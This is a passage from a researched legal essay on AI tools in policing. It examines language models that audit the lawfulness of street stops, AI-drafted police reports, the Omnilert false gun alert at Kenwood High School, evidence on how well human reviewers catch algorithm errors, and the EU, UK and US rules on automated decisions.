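A more basic limitation is that the model judges the officer's account and has no access to the event. o3 was instructed not to discount any written fact, "even if implausible", so an officer who invents a bulge under a coat will get the same approval as one who saw it. Abrams and Choi reply that officers in this city had little reason to lie, because they were almost never punished for unlawful stops, and that about a fifth of their accounts failed the test anyway. They also point out that *Terry* requires an officer to be able to explain a stop, so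 a poor account is a legal problem in itself.

This reply works better for the stops the model rejects. If an officer writes only that a man was acting suspiciously, either he had no good reason or he failed to give it, and a supervisor should want to know which. If he writes that he saw a pistol grip, the stop was lawful only if he is telling the truth, and the model cannot check that.

### Court opinions and body cameras

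Other researchers have tried to predict judges' decisions. *Computationally Assessing Suspicion* (Oliver, Gray and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which police stopped drivers on highways and detained them until a drug dog arrived, the kind of delay at issue in *Rodriguez*. The researchers marked the suspicious factors mentioned in court opinions, such as a driver's nervousness, and used them to predict whether the judge had found reasonable suspicion. They hope such a tool could help judges, lawyers and even police officers draw on thousands of earlier decisions, and might expose judges' implicit biases.

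Abrams and Choi see two problems with this method. First, cases that reach a written opinion are unrepresentative of ordinary stops, since drivers whom police release without finding drugs rarely go to court. Second, the judge who decides a case also writes the description of the facts. A judge who has decided to uphold a detention may dwell on the driver's shaking hands and leave out his good explanation for the trip. A model that predicts the ruling from that description is therefore partly relying on facts chosen to support the ruling.

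*Coding Suspicion* (Crivella, Oliver and Gray, 2018), an earlier paper from the same line of research, proposed predicting both how judges would rule and how likely police were to find drugs. A judge may uphold the detention of drivers who hardly ever have drugs, so one prediction can be high when the other is low. The paper argued that the technology would require judges or legislatures to start setting a numerical threshold, which Simmons also wanted and Kerr opposed.

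In New York, researchers used recordings of the encounters themselves. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, turned body-camera audio into text and trained models to classify it. As court-appointed monitor of the New York police, Denerstein (2026), in *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, gave the judge now overseeing *Floyd* the results of four tests:

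| What the model had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stops and mere conversations that officers had recorded correctly | 91.0% |
| Stops and conversations, however officers had recorded them | 81.7% |
| Real conversations and stops that officers had recorded as conversations | 72.9% |
| Lawful and unlawful stops | 71.6% |

The University of Michigan's press release *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* (2026) summarised the models' accuracy as roughly 72 to 91 per cent. But only the last of the tests concerned lawfulness, and the 91 per cent figure is for deciding whether the police had detained someone at all.

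The 71.6 per cent is also closer to Abrams and Choi's results than it appears. They tested their models on equal numbers of each kind of encounter, so a model that approved every stop would score 50 per cent. On a similarly balanced sample, Llama 3 at its ordinary cut-off would score about 76 per cent.

The New York labels come from ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study by an institute at the City University of New York. They are better in one respect, because retired judges watched the footage instead of relying on the officer's word. The models received only an automatic transcript, which had about 31 errors in every 100 words and often confused who was speaking. If an officer saw a gun and nobody mentioned it, the gun did not appear in the transcript. Much of what the microphone picks up also happens too late to justify the stop. Models that counted words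 and phrases generally did as well as two small fine-tuned language models, which suggests that the models were detecting how police talk during certain kinds of stop more than applying a legal test.

### Auditing past stops

The evidence is strongest for using these models to choose which stops a lawyer should review. Abrams and Choi ranked about 11,500 stops by Llama 3's estimate of whether they were lawful. On their figures, a lawyer who read only the lowest-ranked fifth would find about 69 per cent of all the unlawful stops. About two-thirds of the stops she read would be unlawful, compared with about a fifth if she picked stops at random. A mistake by the model would waste some of her time or let an unlawful stop go unnoticed, but it would not cause anyone to be detained.

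Voigt and colleagues found a similar benefit on a harder task. The monitor's team had reviewed 1,156 encounters that officers had recorded as conversations, and found that 216 were really stops. If the team had started with the 300 encounters that the model ranked as most likely to be stops, it would have found half of the 216 stops after about a quarter of the reviews.

Even an imperfect model could help in New York because existing supervision is weak. In the second quarter of 2025, police supervisors judged 2 per cent of stops unlawful, while the monitor judged 9 per cent unlawful. The monitor's team can review only about 575 encounters a quarter, and officers recorded 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023.

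Researchers can also use a model to look for patterns that a small sample would miss. Abrams and Choi used GPT-4.1 to score all 1,010,099 stops in their city. After they controlled for time, place and officer, stops of non-Hispanic Black men were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be unlawful than stops of non-Hispanic white men. The true gap may be larger, because an officer who is biased against Black men may also describe them as more suspicious than they were.

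Auditors would still have to review some stops at random, because if they read only what the model selects, they would never learn what kinds of unlawful stop it misses. A model also cannot assess stops that officers did not report. According to ISLG, New York officers filed no report for 23 per cent of the people stopped in encounters that the officers themselves had labelled as stops.

### Advising an officer or deciding for her

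Abrams and Choi also imagine an officer describing her reasons aloud and hearing at once whether a stop would be lawful. None of these studies tested this with working officers, and the later draft calls the idea "speculative". The model was trained on accounts from officers who had already made a stop. An officer using it for advice might ask about cases too doubtful for her to have acted on otherwise, and the training data include few of those. She might ignore the advice, or she might learn which phrases lead the model to judge a stop lawful and use them whether or not they are true.

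The model would also have to reject almost all unlawful stops. When Abrams and Choi set Llama 3 to approve no more than about 5 per cent of them, it also rejected 40 per cent of lawful stops. The officer at the railway station would often have to choose between letting a suspect go and overruling the model.

A warning from the model is safer than an approval. An officer who gets a warning that a camera alert and a grey coat are probably not enough for a stop can keep watching the man, as McFadden watched his suspects, and may see something that settles whether she can stop him. An approval may lead her to stop someone she would otherwise have left alone. The existing results could justify a trial of a system that only gives warnings, in which researchers count how many stops it prevents and how many weapons officers miss as a result.

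None of these studies supports replacing the officer's judgment. In Abrams and Choi's data, a person had already noticed something, chosen which facts to report and decided to act. The model never had to single out a suspect, and its data didn't include the people whom officers looked at and left alone. It also gave no reasons for its answers, so a judge would be no better off than the justice of the peace in *Whiteley*.

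The results weaken Rich's claim that a program cannot decide what the facts amount to. Given an honest and complete account, a fine-tuned model agreed with a group of specialist lawyers about as often as their opponent did. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, but they would still depend on somebody to tell them what happened.

### When a model also writes the report

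A language model that judges stops may soon work from accounts drafted by another model. Axon, which sells body cameras, offers Draft One, a product that turns a camera's audio into a draft police report. The officer fills in some missing details, edits the draft and submits it as her own account. Abrams and Choi mention that such reports could be fed into a model like theirs.

Ferguson, who wrote earlier about predictive policing, worries about how police reports drafted by language models will affect the legal standards. Judges and prosecutors apply the reasonable suspicion standard to the account in the report, and minor cases may involve little other investigation. A language model drafting that account may mistranscribe the audio or fill gaps with what such reports usually contain, including legal phrases the officer never used, so the stated grounds for a stop could come partly from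 the software.

Suppose the officer at the station stops the man in the grey coat and shouts twice at him to take his hands out of his pockets, which he does after a moment. A program drafting her report from the audio writes that he refused. The written instructions for o3 list that refusal among the facts that can justify a frisk, so the auditing model approves the frisk. The officer, reading the draft at the end of a long shift, may not remember that he complied. This can happen without either program malfunctioning badly, because the drafting program has learned to write what good reports say, and the auditing model has learned to accept it.

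A third program might then use the same sentence. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that companies now sell prosecutors tools that write first drafts of charges.

Anyone who compared the recording with the report would find the mistake. To do that systematically, auditors need to know which reports began as machine drafts, but some police forces cannot identify them. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, an account of Ferguson's research, reports that police in Lafayette, Indiana, admitted they had "no way to search for these".

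## What human review must consist of

On 20 October 2025, police in Maryland made a stop very similar to that of the imaginary man in the grey coat. Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, eating Doritos and waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice. Omnilert, a program that searches the schools' security video for guns, sent an alert about him, and police arrived with guns drawn. Allen and three friends have since sued. According to the summary of their complaint in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), officers ordered the four teenagers onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun.

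Several people had looked at the alert before the police arrived, and three of them had correctly decided that there was no threat.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The school system and the police gave a joint timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: The school system's director of school safety, its safety manager and a school-safety official from the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
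- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Omnilert's staff had seen the alert first. Matthews reports that they review whatever the software rates above a set threshold, and that they forwarded this alert to the school system and the police. According to the complaint, the software had estimated a 90 per cent probability of a gun.

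The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The alert went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that anyone zooming in on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. School officials said principals receive alerts only for information and should take any concern to the central safety office. They also said staff had been trained, but the inspector general could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

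"Review" can mean confirming an output, checking it against independent evidence, or having the power to refuse. Omnilert's staff confirmed an output by looking at the picture the software had flagged and judging whether it might show a gun. Checking it against independent evidence would have meant learning something not in the picture, for instance by asking a coach what Allen was holding. The official timeline does not record anyone doing that before the police arrived. A reviewer may also have the power to refuse, so that the police do not act if she says no. The three officials could cancel the alert in the system but could not stop a principal who already had the picture from calling the police.

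The officials at Kenwood reached the right answer in about two minutes from the picture alone, so the failure there was not simply that people believed a machine. Allen told The Banner that the same picture, which officers later showed him, "looked like a bag of chips". The review failed because the alert had reached fifteen people, any of whom could set off a police response, so the cancellation had to reach all of them to prevent one. A reviewer's power to reject an alert is worth little if others can act on the alert before the reviewer accepts it.

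The officers who drew their guns received a conclusion without the grounds for it, much like the Laramie police in *Whiteley*. According to the timeline, the report they were responding to did not mention a camera. One of the people who had cancelled the alert was from their own department. Under *Hensley*, an officer may rely on a colleague's suspicion, and it would be odd if the police could do that and still disregard what another colleague had already ruled out. The Court had no reason to consider that question in *Hensley*.

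The company's reviewers removed most of the software's mistakes, filtering out 96 per cent of the objects it flagged, according to the inspector general. But fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they passed on to the county's schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Police were therefore needed for fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags. This figure may understate the hit rate because, as Matthews points out, some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a second look. Even so, an alert that had passed the company's review was very weak evidence that a student had a gun.

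The software may also miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and did not detect the gunman's pistol. A reviewer who sees only what the software flags cannot catch the guns it misses.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

In its guidelines, an association of big-city American police chiefs calls human review "arguably the most important" step in a face search, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise blurred faces. Researchers have measured how well people perform that step, mostly with untrained volunteers.

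Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of photographs to 801 people. Each person saw nine pairs showing two different people whom a commercial face-matching program would wrongly have matched, and three pairs showing the same person. At looser settings, where the program made between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, reviewers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches. At the strictest setting, with at most one false match in 100,000, they accepted 21 per cent. A stricter program makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain involve people who look more alike. The reviewers also did not accept a third of the genuine matches.

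These conditions were easier than those in police work because the pictures were clear and well lit, and nobody told the reviewers what the program had decided. On the other hand, three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Trained examiners would also probably do better.

A second reviewer is likely to make the same mistake as the first when both look at the same pair of lookalikes. If their mistakes were independent, only about 4 per cent of the false matches at the strictest setting would get past both, though 55 per cent of the genuine matches would be rejected by at least one of them. Their decisions are even less independent if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants' answers moved towards those of a fictional "super-recognizer",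 a person with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, even when the participants were themselves good at recognising faces.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people do see the program's answer. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. They judged each pair once without help and again after seeing the output of a program that got every pair right. Some saw a similarity score, and others saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict became more likely to say "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have done so by copying the program. People evidently rely on a program too much in some cases and too little in others.

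Mueller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on rare errors. When half of the pairs showed different people, participants missed a quarter of them, but when only a tenth did, they missed nearly half. This suggests that reviewers will find a plate reader's mistakes hardest to catch when it is nearly always right. Reviewers of a gun-detecting camera may make the opposite mistake. Nearly every picture they see shows an umbrella or a phone, so they may dismiss the one that shows a pistol.

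Other information about a candidate can influence a reviewer more than the program's score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a robber's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him as the culprit. In a second task, the researchers told participants that one randomly chosen candidate had committed similar crimes before, and they picked that candidate most often. In the first task, 110 of the 149 participants, about three-quarters, identified one of the presumably innocent candidates as the robber, even though they could have answered "none of them".

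Few studies have tested police officers. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tried different kinds of explanation on 12 retired Dutch officers who were using a crime-forecasting program. Explanations that combined text with pictures increased their trust in the program without improving their decisions, though the sample was very small. Real stops provide more useful evidence. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent report on six trials in which London police scanned crowds with live face recognition. The researchers were able to assess 42 of the software's alerts. Officers rejected 16 of these and decided to act on 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, but only 8 of those were the people they wanted. The software has improved a great deal since, but the trials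 show the limits of a quick look, because officers discarded many wrong alerts and still stopped the wrong person nearly two times out of three.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued first that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. One of his own experiments illustrates this. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Overall, people added more error to the algorithm's predictions than they removed.

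His second argument is that human review lets agencies and vendors shift blame. An agency can still buy a program that is too unreliable to act alone by promising that a person will approve each decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to that person. The cases here fit this argument. After Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, the sheriff's office that ran the face-search system spoke of a people problem. Omnilert maintained that its software had worked as designed at Kenwood, because it had detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review.

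Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to explain why the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then decide whether the agency may use the algorithm.

Defenders of human review can answer that the experiments mostly test people with little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine tested online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Accountability also seems to help. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that volunteers made fewer errors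 from following an automated aid when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance.

Evidence separate from the automated match probably helps reviewers most. Under an EU directive, police units run airline passengers' details against databases and lists of suspicious traits, and officials then review every match individually. In 2018 and 2019, these officials found that at least five out of every six people the automated check had flagged were wrong matches. Unlike Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers, they did not have to decide by comparing two faces.

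This answer rebuts the claim that people can never oversee a program, but not most of Green's argument. If review works only when reviewers have time, evidence of their own and something to lose, a police force that relies on review ought to show that its reviewers have all three. Time alone is not enough, since the officer investigating Dillon had more than seven months and used none of the contrary evidence he held.

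### The rules that already exist

Legislators and courts have mostly responded by forbidding decisions that rest on a program's output alone. The rules differ in what they cover and when they apply:

| Rule | What it forbids | Main exception | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's face-recognition statute | Using a face match as the only basis for probable cause or a positive identification | None, but police may use a match that additional, independently obtained evidence supports | 1 October 2024 |
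| Detroit settlement | Arresting someone on a face match alone, or on a match plus a line-up based on it | Binds only Detroit police | June 2024, enforceable for four years |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Predicting that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime | 2 February 2025 |
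| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric identification unless two competent people have separately confirmed it | Policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(10) | Taking a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a face search of recorded images | None for this ban, though the same article has exceptions on authorisation | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
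| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him | Where a law authorises them with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention | May 2018 |
| UK Data Protection Act, as amended in 2025 | Solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric identification | Explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision | 5 February 2026 |

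In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the later dates for Articles 14 and 26.

The American rules came out of a series of mistaken arrests that includes Dillon's. Detroit settled a suit by Robert Williams, whom its police had arrested in 2020 after a face search and a line-up. Besides the limits on arrests, the city agreed to train its officers and to audit earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants. Maryland's statute also restricts face searches to a list of mostly serious crimes. Neither the settlement nor the statute sets a standard for reasonable suspicion, so they may not cover an officer who only wants to stop a candidate and check his identity.

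A rule against relying solely on a match is easy to satisfy with weak evidence, such as the line-up in Dillon's case. Detroit's settlement and a new Indiana statute both address this problem. Under the Indiana statute, police who identify a suspect by face recognition may not hold a line-up unless there is "other evidence" that he committed the crime (quoted in Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, 2026).

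Europe's requirements have broad exceptions. Article 14(5) lets a member state exempt its police from the two-person check if it considers the check disproportionate. Article 26(10) requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an equivalent authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they search recorded images for a particular suspect. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, which is what the police were doing when they first searched for Dillon. The ban on adverse decisions based solely on the system's output would still apply.

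None of the AI Act articles in the table would have helped Allen, because a gun-detection camera does not identify anyone or predict that anyone will offend. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers automated decisions of any kind, but only if they are "solely" automated, and several people took part in the decision to send police to Kenwood. Whether it applies therefore depends on how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that the agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, but the wording of Article 11 is similar, so an officer who nearly always acts on alerts might not count as having made a decision.

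The same court gave its fullest account of review in its ruling on passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), in June 2022. It upheld the directive but read it narrowly:

1. People must set the criteria for picking out passengers in advance. A self-learning system may not change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.
2. An official must individually review each match, under clear and precise rules that keep reviews consistent.
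3. If the official and the program disagree, the official's conclusion prevails.
4. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that he can decide whether to challenge them.
5. A court hearing his challenge must be able to see the evidence and the criteria.

The third point gives the reviewer the power that the officials at Kenwood lacked in practice. The judges also worried that a passenger would lose his right to an effective remedy if nobody could tell why a program had produced a match. This concern is close to Brennan-Marquez's argument for explanations, although the ruling interprets one directive and does not govern other kinds of police technology.

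Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its limits on automated police decisions. Until February 2026, its police could not take a significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a similar restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, police must tell the person about the decision and let him comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. They can skip these steps if, for example, following them would prejudice the prevention of crime, but a person must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

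The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk who presses "approve" all day should not count as meaningful involvement. But any reconsideration of a ten-minute detention would normally come after the police had let the man go. If the station in the earlier example were in London, the law on stop and search would protect him more than the data protection rules would. As in *O'Hara*, the constable needs reasonable grounds of her own, and the data protection rules give her no power to stop anyone.

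### Corroboration before the stop

Of the proposed safeguards, only requiring corroboration can prevent a wrongful stop after an alert has gone out. Police would have to find evidence other than the alert before detaining anyone.

Human review need not delay the police response to a gun alert, because someone else can check the alert while officers drive to the scene. The usual objection is that an officer facing a possible gunman has no time, which is true at the moment she confronts him, but the check can start before then. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's call and the first officer's arrival, and one question to the central safety office would have revealed that the alert had been cancelled. An officer who arrives without an answer can often watch from a distance, look at the person's hands or study the picture herself.

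When the alert is right, an officer who waits for a second sign from an armed man puts herself and bystanders at risk, and once in a while somebody will die because she waited. But drawing guns on teenagers is dangerous too, and by the inspector general's figures, police who answered every alert this way would face at least 99 unnecessary confrontations for every necessary one. The U.S. Supreme Court made no exception for guns in *Florida v. J.L.*, but it left open whether a bomb threat would be different and whether officials in schools and airports may conduct protective searches on less evidence than they would need elsewhere. A judge might therefore treat Kenwood more leniently than the railway station.

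A face search after a crime is seldom that urgent, so requiring corroboration has few drawbacks beyond the detectives' time and the loss of cases in which they find nothing more. It is harder to decide what counts as corroboration. Argueta and colleagues found that a line-up adds little. Their 104 participants first learned a man's face by sorting photographs and then looked at six pictures one by one. When the man was among them, participants picked him 55 per cent of the time. In other line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that a program could find. Participants picked the lookalike in 8 per cent of these line-ups when the program had searched 500 images, and in 20 per cent when it had searched 24,000.

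So a witness is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the candidate from the larger search when that candidate is guilty as when he is innocent. If the candidate has a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier example, a witness's pick raises that chance to about 21 per cent, which is far too low for an arrest. The participants were students looking only at photographs of Black men, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the databases that police search can hold thousands of times as many pictures, and will contain closer lookalikes.

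A better rule would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's looks, such as the plate search in Dillon's case or the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps.

### Disclosure and logging

One safeguard after a stop is to make prosecutors disclose the alert and its error rates to the court and the defence. For a gun alert, that means the picture, the score, the software version, and who reviewed the alert and what they decided. For a face search, it means the original image and the complete candidate list with scores. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant this kind of information about a face search, including the software's error rates.

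Disclosure is more useful in face-search cases than in gun cases, because the search result usually leads to a charge and the defence has months to examine it. It means more work for prosecutors and requires vendors to reveal some of what they keep secret, and a force may have to drop a case if its supplier refuses to cooperate. Disclosure would not have helped Allen, whose stop led to no prosecution. Its main value in gun cases is indirect, since a force that expects to explain its error rates in court has a reason to measure them.

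A log of every alert, showing who reviewed it and what police found, would also cover people like Allen. Such a log becomes informative quite quickly. If a force logs 50 stops after gun alerts and finds no gun, it can be about 95 per cent confident that its hit rate is below 6 per cent, provided the 50 are typical. Maryland's education inspector general could not have reported how few of Baltimore County's alerts needed the police if nobody had kept count.

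Face searches need a slightly different log, one that covers every search and not only those that led to a name in a police report. Otherwise it will omit the searches that produced only bad candidates. Keeping the log takes officers' time, but the greater drawback is the risk to privacy. A list of innocent people whom police have stopped can become a reason to stop them again, as with the points system in Los Angeles. Auditors seldom need names, so the police could store them separately or delete them once people have had enough time to complain.

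### Testing and approval before use

Police could also have an outside body test a system before they use it. Sinha's framework would have judges assess reliability case by case, but testing beforehand protects people who never see a judge. Vendors usually test software by itself. The evidence on reviewers suggests testing the software and the reviewers together, because police stop the people whom the software flags and a reviewer confirms. Edakoth and colleagues compared four face-matching programs of similar accuracy. At the strictest setting, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many of some programs' mistakes as of others', a difference that a police force would have missed if it had compared the programs on accuracy alone.

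To test a gun-detecting camera this way, people would walk past it with umbrellas, phones and replica pistols while its reviewers worked a normal shift. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images, which also keeps the screeners alert for weapons, since they rarely encounter them. A police force could add known wrong matches to its face examiners' work, and set off fireworks to test ShotSpotter's sensors and human reviewers. Each test costs money and delays the system's introduction, and review has a running cost as well. Baltimore County set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5 per student.

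The last proposal would require elected representatives to approve a system before police buy or use it. A council can settle questions that a reviewer cannot, such as whether the city wants the cameras, who should receive the alerts and whether an alert justifies sending officers with their guns drawn. Approval takes months, so it cannot be used to check an individual gun alert or face search, but it does not slow the response to one once the system is running. Police object that the requirement delays useful tools. San Francisco began requiring these votes in 2019, but in March 2024 its voters allowed police to use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

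Green's own criticism could apply to a vote, which can make a bad system seem respectable just as a reviewer can. A majority may also readily approve cameras that will mostly flag other people's children. This is why he wants the evidence before the vote, and a council that had seen the test results and the log would at least know what it was approving.

The Kenwood students are asking a judge to require some of this after the fact. In their complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026), they allege that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the students want an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or anything comparable until there are adequate procedures for verifying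 alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.
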